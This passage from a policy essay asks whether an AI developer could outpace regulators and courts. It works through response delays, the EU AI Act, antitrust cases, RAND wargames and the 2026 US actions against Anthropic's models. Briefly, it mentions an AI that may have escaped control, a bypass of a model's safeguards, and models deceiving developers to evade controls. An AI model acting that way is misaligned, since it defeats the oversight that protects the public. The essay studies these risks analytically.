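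The revenue figures are harder to interpret. A ninefold rise in ten months shows that some businesses adopt AI very quickly, but much of the rise came from coding assistants, which spread unusually easily. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) likewise presents evidence from the wider economy that fits both slow integration of AI and the early stage of a large change, since electricity took decades to produce measurable productivity gains.

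The two sides disagree less about what would follow if AI became as capable as the best humans at nearly everything. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement from November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such AI would not be a normal technology if it arrived within the next decade. They doubt that anyone can build it in a laboratory, because they think it would have to learn from slow interaction with the real world. Both sides agree that a secret period of very rapid improvement would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one. Narayanan and Kapoor had already conceded in a footnote to their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself recursively, though in 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to this. METR's finding that AI research automation probably sped up Anthropic's progress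 makes that judgement less secure, but it does not show that hospitals or factories will change faster.

### How much power is enough

Slow factories and nuclear weapons are obstacles mainly to a developer that wants to dominate the world. Ignoring a regulator takes far less power, as the table shows.

| Route | What escaping one regulator might take | What dominating other states might take |
|---|---|---|
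| Economic | Customers who would suffer badly from a shutdown | More than half of the world's output |
| Political | Officials who delay or abandon a case | Obedience from governments that still have armies |
| Military | Enough force or disruption to make a raid too costly | A way to prevent nuclear retaliation |

A single company seems unlikely to achieve domination. To dominate economically, it would need physical capital that doubled in weeks or months, and to dominate militarily, it would need a reliable way to stop nuclear missiles. In either case, it would have to get there before its own government intervened.

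Escaping one regulator for a year or two is much easier to imagine. A developer could do it with models not much better than today's if the state had come to rely on them and no rival could supply a good substitute. The company could be weaker than the state and still make enforcement so disruptive that officials preferred to negotiate. Large banks and defence contractors sometimes get lenient treatment for the same reason. Those firms still obey most laws, however, and a government that felt threatened could decide to enforce the law despite the disruption.

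A temporary escape from enforcement could also be a step towards domination, because the developer could use the time to grow. If software progress were ten times faster than today, a year without enforcement would give the developer ten years of progress at today's pace. But if its physical capital doubled once a year, $1 trillion of factories and machines would become $2 trillion in that year, still only half a percent of what the rest of the world owns.

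## How long legislatures and courts take to respond

Premise 4 holds that institutions would be too slow to stop a developer within a year, and the record is mixed. The European Union took more than three years to enact its AI law after first proposing it, but in 2008 the US Congress took less than two weeks to approve $700 billion for rescuing banks.

### Three delays and a deadline

Split the response time into noticing (*N*), deciding (*D*) and putting the decision into effect (*E*), and let *P* be the time the developer needs to gain enough power to resist enforcement. If both clocks start when its rapid progress begins, premise 4 requires

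*N* + *D* + *E* > *P*

Suppose a developer needs two years to become too important to shut down. A regulator that takes six months to notice, a year to decide and three months to carry out its decision will finish with three months to spare. If the developer hides its progress for another four months, the regulator will finish a month too late. Four months of appeals would cause the same delay.

Several institutions could act against the same developer, and only one has to act in time. A competition authority may need five years to win a case, while a judge can grant an emergency injunction within a day. The inequality therefore has to hold for the fastest institution that could stop the developer, so examples of slow laws and lawsuits are not enough to establish premise 4.

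*P* is much harder to estimate than the delays. With the growth values Chan and colleagues use, software progress would become ten times as fast about 15 months after full automation. The developer would then have to turn its better AI into loyal customers, political allies or weapons. That might take another year or two, or it might never happen.

### Why law falls behind technology

In a 2011 essay, the legal scholar Gary Marchant described the pacing problem, the growing gap between technology and law. He argued that technologies such as computing and gene sequencing were improving exponentially while legislatures, agencies and courts were becoming slower to adapt. He added that lawmakers had written many existing laws on the assumption that technology would stay roughly the same.

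Procedure explains much of the delay. A US agency normally has to publish a draft rule, then collect and answer public comments, before it can issue the final version. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes the requirements that have been added to this process, including cost-benefit analysis, environmental assessments and review by the president's staff. Agency lawyers look for anything a court might strike down and can veto parts of a draft, so officials write rules to withstand possible lawsuits. Legal scholars call this hardening of the process *ossification*. In a fast-moving field, the technology may have changed by the time the rule takes effect.

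Agencies can avoid some of this delay by issuing informal guidance or bringing cases against individual companies. Dickinson objects that these methods are less open and make officials less accountable. But they are faster, and an agency worried about a runaway developer would probably use them.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a second problem that faster procedure would not solve. While a technology is new, society can change it easily, but nobody can foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission in the early twentieth century, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Collingridge advised governments to prefer technologies and policies they could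 easily correct later.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI. Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, but they may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

In the inequality, Collingridge's dilemma makes *N* long at first and *E* long afterwards. Cars took decades to go from a novelty to a necessity, which gave governments many chances to change course. If AI progress became ten times faster, officials might have only months between the first clear evidence of a problem and the time when hospitals and ministries could not do without the developer's model.

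### Passing a new statute

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their uses. During the negotiations, the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, added a chapter on general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPTs, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The EU published the final law on 12 July 2024, nearly 39 months after the proposal. One advantage of the delay was that a law passed within a year would not have included that chapter.

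Regulators had to wait after the EU AI Act's publication before they could enforce it. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that when an EU law "enters into force", this often only starts a transition period, and that regulators can enforce each duty only from its later "application" date. Developers of general-purpose models had to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data from August 2025. The Commission could not fine them until August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

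The law's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit assessment and policing, are taking even longer. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026. To help companies comply, the Commission had asked two European standards bodies in 2023 to write technical standards by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. They published their first standard in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

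The EU gave companies more time just before its rules for high-risk AI were due to apply. It published the amendment on 24 July, nine days before the deadline, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Most of the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices and toys from 2 August 2028. Legal 500 points out that these dates are fixed, so they will not move automatically if the standards are late again. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU delayed the rules without fixing this.

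The postponement matters less to premise 4 than it first appears, because the EU did not delay the duties on general-purpose models, which are the ones aimed at leading developers. It also strengthened its AI Office, which can now investigate, demand information, carry out inspections and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for continuing violations. These powers cover certain AI systems, including some built on general-purpose models. The EU took more than five years to reach this point, but it can now open a case without repeating that process.

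In December 2026, the US Congress had several bills before it but had not passed a law on the most capable AI models. Lawmakers had known about the issue since at least May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that the government should consider licensing powerful models. Dickinson cites a count of more than 150 AI bills in the Congress that ended in January 2025. The delay has been in *D*, because legislators disagree about what to do and each bill needs a majority in both chambers.

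### The case that existing law is enough

Dickinson thinks new technology rarely needs a new statute. Fraud is illegal whether a person commits it by letter or with a chatbot, and the general law of negligence, contracts and defamation also applies to AI. On this view, the lack of an AI statute does not leave developers free to do as they like.

Part of his argument depends on the difference between a rule and a standard. A speed limit is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. Drivers know exactly what a speed limit requires, but someone has to choose the number beforehand. A standard leaves the judgment to a court that knows the facts, so it is less likely to go out of date.

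Dickinson cites the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as a cautionary example. Congress passed it in 1986 to deal with hackers who broke into government systems, then widened it in 1996 to cover almost any computer connected to the internet. Under a broad reading, an employee who checked personal email at work might have broken federal law. The Supreme Court did not interpret the act until 2021, when it rejected that reading. Prosecutors used the law throughout those 35 years, and employers used it too after Congress allowed private parties to sue. Prosecutors and private parties can therefore enforce a law for decades while its meaning is in dispute, although some defendants may suffer for conduct it never covered.

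The critics are right that the time needed to pass a statute often overstates how long the law takes to respond. But Dickinson wants the law to respond after someone has been harmed, which works only if the wrongdoer can still pay and still obeys courts when the case ends. If the five-premise argument is right, these conditions may not hold.

A developer could also become very powerful without breaking any general law. It may buy chips, keep its best model to itself and win customers with a better product. US competition law forbids some ways of gaining or protecting a monopoly, but it does not forbid a company from having one because customers prefer its product. In that case, a court would have nothing to enforce unless legislators had passed a new law.

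### Antitrust cases that lasted about five years

Competition law is a good test of the critics' view because it consists mostly of broad standards and needed no update for the internet. The Sherman Act, the main US law against monopolies, dates from 1890.

In May 1998 the Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft, accusing it of illegally protecting the monopoly of its Windows operating system, partly by promoting its own web browser over Netscape's. A trial judge ordered the company split in two in June 2000. A year later an appeals court reversed that order but agreed that Microsoft had broken the law. The final judgment, in November 2002, limited Microsoft's contracts with computer makers and required it to share technical information with other software companies. By then AOL had bought Netscape, and Microsoft dominated the browser market.

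The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020 for paying Apple and other companies to make Google the default search engine. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google was an illegal monopolist, and he issued his final judgment in September 2025. ChatGPT was released during the case, and Mehta wrote that generative AI had changed the case's course. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he restricted exclusive contracts for Google's AI app, Gemini, which had not existed when the case began.

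The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had less success against Meta. It sued in December 2020 over the company's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, both of which it had reviewed and allowed at the time. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had to prove that Meta currently had a monopoly, and that it had failed to do so because TikTok and YouTube were now strong competitors. He noted that only 17% of the time people spent on Facebook, and 7% of the time they spent on Instagram, went to viewing content from friends. The FTC might also have lost an earlier case, but it would not have had to address competition from TikTok.

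The markets in the Microsoft, Google and Meta cases all changed faster than the courts could deal with them. Microsoft gained from the delay because its rival in the browser market collapsed. Google and Meta faced new competition by the time of judgment, so restraining them was less urgent. The argument that one AI developer could outpace its rivals and the law depends on the Microsoft pattern, in which the defendant grows stronger during the case. The Google and Meta cases are better evidence for the view that rivals catch up.

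Counting from the complaint leaves out *N* and part of *D*. More than eight years passed between Meta's purchase of Instagram and the lawsuit challenging it. But a lawsuit can restrain a company before judgment. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, later said the company failed to build the leading phone operating system because the antitrust case against it was a distraction.

Judges can also act much faster than they did in these trials. The Justice Department asked for an order against Microsoft in October 1997, in an earlier dispute over the same browser, and a judge granted a preliminary injunction less than eight weeks later. An appeals court overturned it the following June. When the US government sued *The New York Times* in June 1971 to stop it from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, the Supreme Court decided the case 15 days later. The orders and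 injunctions involving Anthropic in 2026 also took far less time than an antitrust trial.

The drawback of speed is that a judge who acts within weeks has heard less evidence and may have to rely on one side's experts. A five-year case gives a company a fair chance to show that it did nothing wrong.

### Laws passed within days

Legislatures can also act quickly. On 20 September 2008, five days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the US Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal to buy up to $700 billion of troubled assets. The House of Representatives rejected a longer version on 29 September, and share prices plunged. On 3 October the House passed an amended bill, and President Bush signed it the same day, 13 days after the Treasury's proposal.

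The Treasury carried out the law just as quickly. Less than two weeks after the signing, it decided to buy shares in the banks instead of their bad assets, which it could do because Congress had given it wide discretion.

Congress was faster still in March 2020. Senate Republicans introduced the first version of the CARES Act, a pandemic relief package of about $2.2 trillion, on 19 March. It became law on 27 March, and the first payments reached people's bank accounts about two weeks later. Haste caused mistakes, and government auditors found that about $1.4 billion had gone to dead people.

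These two laws mainly handed out money, so the banks and households that received it had little reason to oppose them. A law to restrain a leading AI developer would have a rich opponent with many influential customers. The Emergency Banking Act of 1933 is a closer precedent because it let the government decide which banks could reopen after President Roosevelt closed every bank in the country on 6 March. Congress passed the act in a single day, three days after the closure, and many members voted without having read it.

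In all three emergencies, the problem was obvious because banks were failing or hospitals were filling up, so *N* was short and Congress was under heavy pressure to agree. A developer's unreleased model might begin to improve rapidly without causing visible disruption until much later. Congress also relied on existing departments to carry out its decisions, and an AI law that required a new agency would take longer to have any effect.

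### The delays at ten times today's pace

The table compares these responses. For the lawsuits, it leaves out any appeal after the judgment shown.

| Response | Start | End | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: publication | Proposal, April 2021 | July 2024 | 3.2 years |
| EU AI Act: power to fine developers of general-purpose models | Proposal, April 2021 | August 2026 | 5.3 years |
| EU AI Act: last high-risk rules | Proposal, April 2021 | August 2028 | 7.3 years |
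| US v. Microsoft | Complaint, May 1998 | Final judgment, November 2002 | 4.5 years |
| US v. Google (search) | Complaint, October 2020 | Final judgment, September 2025 | 4.9 years |
| FTC v. Meta | Complaint, December 2020 | Judgment, November 2025 | 4.9 years |
| US bank rescue | Proposal, 20 September 2008 | 3 October 2008 | 13 days |
| US pandemic relief | First bill, 19 March 2020 | 27 March 2020 | 8 days |

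If AI progressed ten times as fast as it does today, a case as long as the one against Google would span as much progress as 49 years at today's pace. A law passed as quickly as the bank rescue would span the equivalent of a little over four months.

The conversion assumes that progress is ten times as fast from the first day to the last. This is plausible for 13 days but much less so for five years, during which AI might approach the limits of its algorithms or hardware. The conversion also assumes that all AI progress speeds up equally. If only software progress became ten times faster while compute grew as before, Forethought's estimate implies an overall speed-up of 5.5 times, and the Google case would span 27 years of progress. Finally, the conversion assumes that courts work at their present speed, although judges and lawyers could use AI to get through documents faster.

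The developer would still have only five calendar years to build factories or train an army. But that could be long enough for the state to become dependent on the developer, so an ordinary antitrust case or new statute begun after the acceleration would probably come too late. An emergency law would probably come in time if officials noticed the problem within the first few months. Premise 4 therefore depends more on *N* than on how long legislatures and courts usually take.

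### How officials decide under surprise

Role-playing exercises give some evidence of how officials might behave in those months. The US research organization RAND runs *Infinite Potential*, a series of games about AI crises. In one scenario, Cyber Surprise, which RAND wrote up in March 2026, American intelligence agencies discover that China has built an AI system that can find and repair software flaws. The United States begins to lose its secret access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit American banks, factories and telephone companies, but nobody can establish whether China launched them, its AI escaped control, or someone else was responsible.

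In six sessions RAND held in 2025, its own analysts, outside experts and some former senior national security officials played the cabinet-level committee that advises the president in an emergency. According to Faster, Please!'s *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, many players wanted to sabotage a Chinese AI system or use the remaining access before it disappeared, and some suggested stealing the model. But they did not know how capable the system was or how American models compared, and they complained that they had no prepared plan.

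Surprise seems to have made these players more willing to act but no better informed. However, their opponent was a foreign state. Against an American company, officials could use police and court orders, so they would have less reason to choose sabotage, but they would have to justify their actions to a judge.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six related RAND games in which an American developer told the government it had built human-level AI and asked for support. Players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who believed that the first developer to reach this level would gain a major advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players also had to judge whether the company's technical claims were true.

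Some groups were slower to decide. RAND's *Infinite Potential* also includes seven games about a foreign influence campaign that exploited anger about AI. In these games, players struggled to work out who was responsible and to agree on a response soon enough to be useful.

These games cannot show that AI would outpace governments, because their scenarios start from that assumption. Most also leave out the lawsuits and parliamentary votes that slow real decisions. They are more useful for showing what information officials would need but lack.

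European officials had the same difficulty. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals were using an AI model to carry out cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer. The players had no agreed threshold for declaring a crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. Acting against the developer would also have meant admitting their own failure.

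The players could not test the model independently, so they relied on what the developer chose to tell them. A real developer in that position could lengthen both *N* and *D* by answering slowly or leaving things out.

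## What happened when the US government acted quickly against AI developers

Real officials have moved much faster than the players in these exercises. The US government acted against Anthropic twice in 2026 and got results within hours each time. In February it began removing the company's models from federal agencies, and in June it forced the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. The June dispute is simpler because the two sides settled it without a court ruling.

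### The order that took Fable 5 offline

The Brennan Center (2026) describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5, a more tightly restricted model. Anthropic received an export-control directive covering both models at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. US export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even within the United States. The directive cited national security but gave no details.

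Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone that evening. The government had not ordered a general shutdown, according to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. Its other models stayed online.

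Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which raised fears that attackers could use the model for hacking. Anthropic replied that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration it reviewed, the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The company warned that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. A senior White House official told Politico that the administration had spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate and had used export controls only as "a last resort."

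The Commerce Department partly eased the controls on 26 June by clearing Mythos 5 for a small set of approved organizations. On 1 July Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls and that Fable 5 would return gradually, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). In his letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, coordinate with the government on future models, and offer Mythos 5 only to approved US organizations. The government therefore gained commitments about models Anthropic had not yet released from a suspension that lasted 19 days.

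### The ban on Anthropic's models in federal agencies

The earlier dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded the contractual right to use Anthropic's Claude for all lawful purposes. It had used the model since 2024. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but still refused to allow Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next.

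On 24 February Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk to national security and cut it off from government work. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though the Pentagon and some others had six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The same day, the General Services Administration, which buys technology for other agencies, suspended all of Anthropic's models on its shared AI service, and the federal personnel office blocked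 access to Claude.

The formal justification came later, in a four-page memo that Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote on 2 March. It contained the government's entire rationale. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received his letter the next day. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating and told him "we are very close here."

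### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, sections 3252 and 4713, that allow the Pentagon to exclude risky suppliers. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, and it filed both cases on 9 March.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked the two directives and the designation under section 3252. She delayed the injunction for seven days and left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means (Lin, 2026). The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency order to keep the ban in force during the appeal.

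In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which heard the challenge to section 4713, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. The judges had not yet decided whether the designation was legal. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but considered it a fairly limited financial risk to one company. They were more concerned about judges telling the military which AI supplier to keep during an active conflict. The court agreed to speed up the case and scheduled the argument for 19 May.

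Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and that it had given the company no chance to respond before punishing it. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system, and she held that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She made the injunction permanent and refused to delay it by even a week.

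On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on section 4713, by two votes to one. That law covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no quarrel" with the California ruling because the two statutes differ. The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, while the government-wide ban remains blocked. A law firm's analysis, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), notes that the government needed only one win.

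On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the panel turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and as of 20 November the court had not announced a decision. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

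### How voluntary review became informal licensing

The Fable shutdown came ten days after Trump signed an executive order with a milder approach. Under the order, dated 2 June, agencies had to design a voluntary framework by 1 August. Developers in the framework would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The National Security Agency would run classified tests to determine which models the framework covered.

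On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organizations the government had vetted. According to the geopolitical analysis firm Stratfor, it did this under pressure from the administration. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default," but that cooperating was the best way to get wider access later. Two weeks after the Fable shutdown, the government could restrict a leading product before its release, without taking anything offline.

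Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued the same day that the supposedly voluntary programme was an involuntary preapproval system. According to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) noted that the public still did not know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments.

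Early access could help officials notice a problem sooner. But the order describes a review before release, so a developer that kept its best model for internal use might never have to submit it.

### What the cases show about speed

The table shows how long each step took and how much progress AI would make in that time if it advanced ten times as fast as it does today.

| Step | Time taken | Equivalent progress at today's pace |
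|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter to shutdown of Fable 5 | Same evening | A few days at most |
| Anthropic's lawsuit to preliminary injunction | 17 days | 6 months |
| Export-control letter to return of Fable 5 | 19 days | 6 months |
| Emergency motion to D.C. Circuit's refusal | 28 days | 9 months |
| Lawsuit to final ruling in California | 171 days | 4.7 years |
| Lawsuit to D.C. Circuit's ruling | 200 days | 5.5 years |

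These are strong counterexamples to premise 4, which requires even the fastest institution to be too slow. When the executive already has the legal power it needs, it can decide and act within hours, even against a product with hundreds of millions of users. Commerce could use existing export controls, so it did not have to wait for Congress to pass an AI law. Howard and Lerman (2026) reported in December, in *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence*, that officials have also used supply-chain powers against the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

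In these lawsuits, courts issued interim orders within weeks but took about half a year to reach final rulings. If AI advanced ten times as fast, it would progress about as much in that half year as it would at today's pace in five years, the length of the case against Google. Interim orders would therefore matter most in a dispute with a rapidly improving developer.

The courts' speed can also work against the government. In both lawsuits, the judges were deciding whether to restrain the government, and the California court protected the developer. A developer that really was about to escape control could use the same procedure to get a judge to suspend the order against it. Its chances would depend on the evidence. The record before Lin was thin, and emails contradicted the official explanation. The D.C. Circuit was reluctant to override a national security judgment even before ruling on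 the law, so an order backed by better evidence might well stay in force during a lawsuit.

### What a more powerful developer could do differently

The June directive restricted who could use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but did not require Anthropic to stop training new models, and by August the company had a stronger one in internal use. Barring foreign employees from the two models could have slowed the company's research, depending on how many of its researchers were foreign, but American employees could presumably have kept using them. Taking a popular model offline may even free some chips for research, though the developer loses the revenue. A government would have to stop training and internal research to interrupt an intelligence explosion, and neither case tested whether it could.

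The government also learned of the problem because people outside Anthropic could test Fable 5. The action that followed took hours, but if Anthropic had used the model only internally, Amazon's researchers could not have examined it, and officials might not have known about the problem for months.

The government also did not have to use force in June, because Anthropic disabled the models itself while objecting to the order. If a developer had refused, officials would have had to choose between fines, arrests and cutting off its data centers, each of which could take longer and go wrong.

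Anthropic was also far less powerful than the developer in the five-premise argument. In the February meeting, Hegseth told the company that the Pentagon had many other vendors. But the government already had trouble doing without Anthropic's products. Trump gave some agencies six months to replace them and threatened the company with criminal consequences if it did not help during that time. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency and NASA were beginning to use it, according to news reports that Lin cites. The injunction had lifted the general ban by then, but less than two months earlier, the president had written that the government would never do business with the company again.

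The US District Court for the Northern District of California also found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once it is running on Pentagon systems. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which the Pentagon would test before using. A government that holds its own copy would therefore not lose its AI as soon as it quarrelled with the developer. It would be more vulnerable when it needed a better version, especially if no other company could supply one.

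The government's actions did not stop Anthropic from growing. The company told the court that a full ban could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, and more than 100 business customers contacted it, worried about the designation. Yet its run-rate revenue more than doubled between April and the end of October. The injunction explains part of this growth, because it blocked the broadest penalties starting in early April. The D.C. Circuit also mentioned evidence that refusing the Pentagon had been good publicity.

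### The case for fast action and its cost

Officials had reason to act quickly. If the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards had been as dangerous as they feared, attackers could have exploited it during a long public process. The White House official's comment also suggests they tried persuasion first, at least for a few hours. But the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether Fable 5 was more dangerous than models already on the market.

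The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not be able to limit what the military may lawfully do. After the April ruling, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company," according to the government technology site MeriTalk. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticizes Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty such limits create for military planners. The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* reports that the D.C. Circuit's majority worried that an overly restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail.

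This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin never prevented it from doing. It is a much weaker reason to ban Claude from the housing finance agency or to forbid a military contractor from using it in unrelated work.

Critics object that officials acted quickly because they had few clear rules to follow. The Atlantic Council argues that the United States has no clear public process for restricting an AI model that is already in use. Export controls normally target defined uses, such as developing a weapon, but the June order cut off a class of people from a commercial service. The Commerce Department usually explains its restrictions publicly, but it negotiated this agreement in private, so other developers had to guess what might trigger the next order. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes the general pattern as case-by-case intervention without clear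 rules.

Just Security, a law and policy journal, calls key parts of the June executive order's review process "undefined or inscrutable." It warns that voluntary regulation can still be powerful, because companies often sign up out of self-interest, and that the order could strengthen both the White House and the industry. An unpublished agreement might give a large developer influence over the rules while smaller competitors do not know what they are.

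The government also moved quickly in February partly because it skipped steps that the law required. Before excluding a supplier under section 3252, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. Hegseth announced the penalty before taking these steps. A lawful exclusion would have taken longer than the few hours between Trump's post and the first agency bans. The delay might still be short. The Pentagon produced its memo, determination and letter within three days, although it later conceded procedural errors. The D.C. Circuit treated the shortcuts under section 4713 as harmless. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes that ruling for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words suggest it had different threats in mind.

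The Atlantic Council proposes that the government keep its emergency powers but first make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm, which congressional committees would receive within 48 hours. Orders would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed them with new evidence. The Fable order lasted 19 days, so the time limit would not have affected it. But Commerce would have had to set out its evidence before Anthropic switched off the models, which might have delayed the shutdown.

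## Why a law in force might not be enforced

The Fable 5 order took effect within hours because officials wanted to enforce it and Anthropic obeyed. Premise 5 concerns cases in which one of those conditions is missing. A slow law eventually binds the developer, but when nobody enforces a law, *E*, the time needed to put a decision into effect, has no upper limit. It then hardly matters how quickly legislators or judges decided.

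### What regulators can see inside a developer

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) warned that the most advanced AI systems will first be used inside the companies that build them, where an intelligence explosion could let a company accumulate power unnoticed. In most of the more than 20 enacted and proposed US and EU legal texts it examined, "deploy" could mean more than releasing a product, and some definitions explicitly included internal use. The wording of the law is therefore often less of an obstacle to enforcement than the difficulty of finding out what a company is doing.

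California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is one of the most explicit laws on internal use of AI models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), is very similar. Both require large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and to send the state a confidential summary every three months. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that officials receive only these summaries, not the underlying test results, and cannot check them independently. Developers must also review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word.

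Three months between summaries is also a long time for a model that changes daily. In Kwon and Casper's example, a developer assesses a model in January, then spends February training it further and connecting it to new tools. If the developer classes each change as minor, it need not disclose anything until the next summary, by which time the model may be far more capable. If AI advanced ten times as fast as it does today, those three months would bring as much progress as 30 months do now.

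The EU AI Act applies to systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", and Kwon and Casper think this includes internal deployment. The act exempts AI built solely for scientific research, but they argue that a company speeding up its commercial model development would not qualify. However, *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) calls the act's coverage an open question. Even if the act applies, developers must report in detail on a model's capabilities only when they put it on the market. For a model they use only internally, European officials mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety procedures.

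Officials can often demand more information, but they have to know what to ask for and whom to ask. Under a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the Energy Department could request a developer's code and model weights. Kwon and Casper object that a company could run a powerful internal model for years without giving the department any reason to ask. New York will require large developers to register, which identifies the companies but not the models they use.

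Incident reports could help, but SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Most of the categories in the text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, but it might qualify under a clause about models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. That clause applies only if the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

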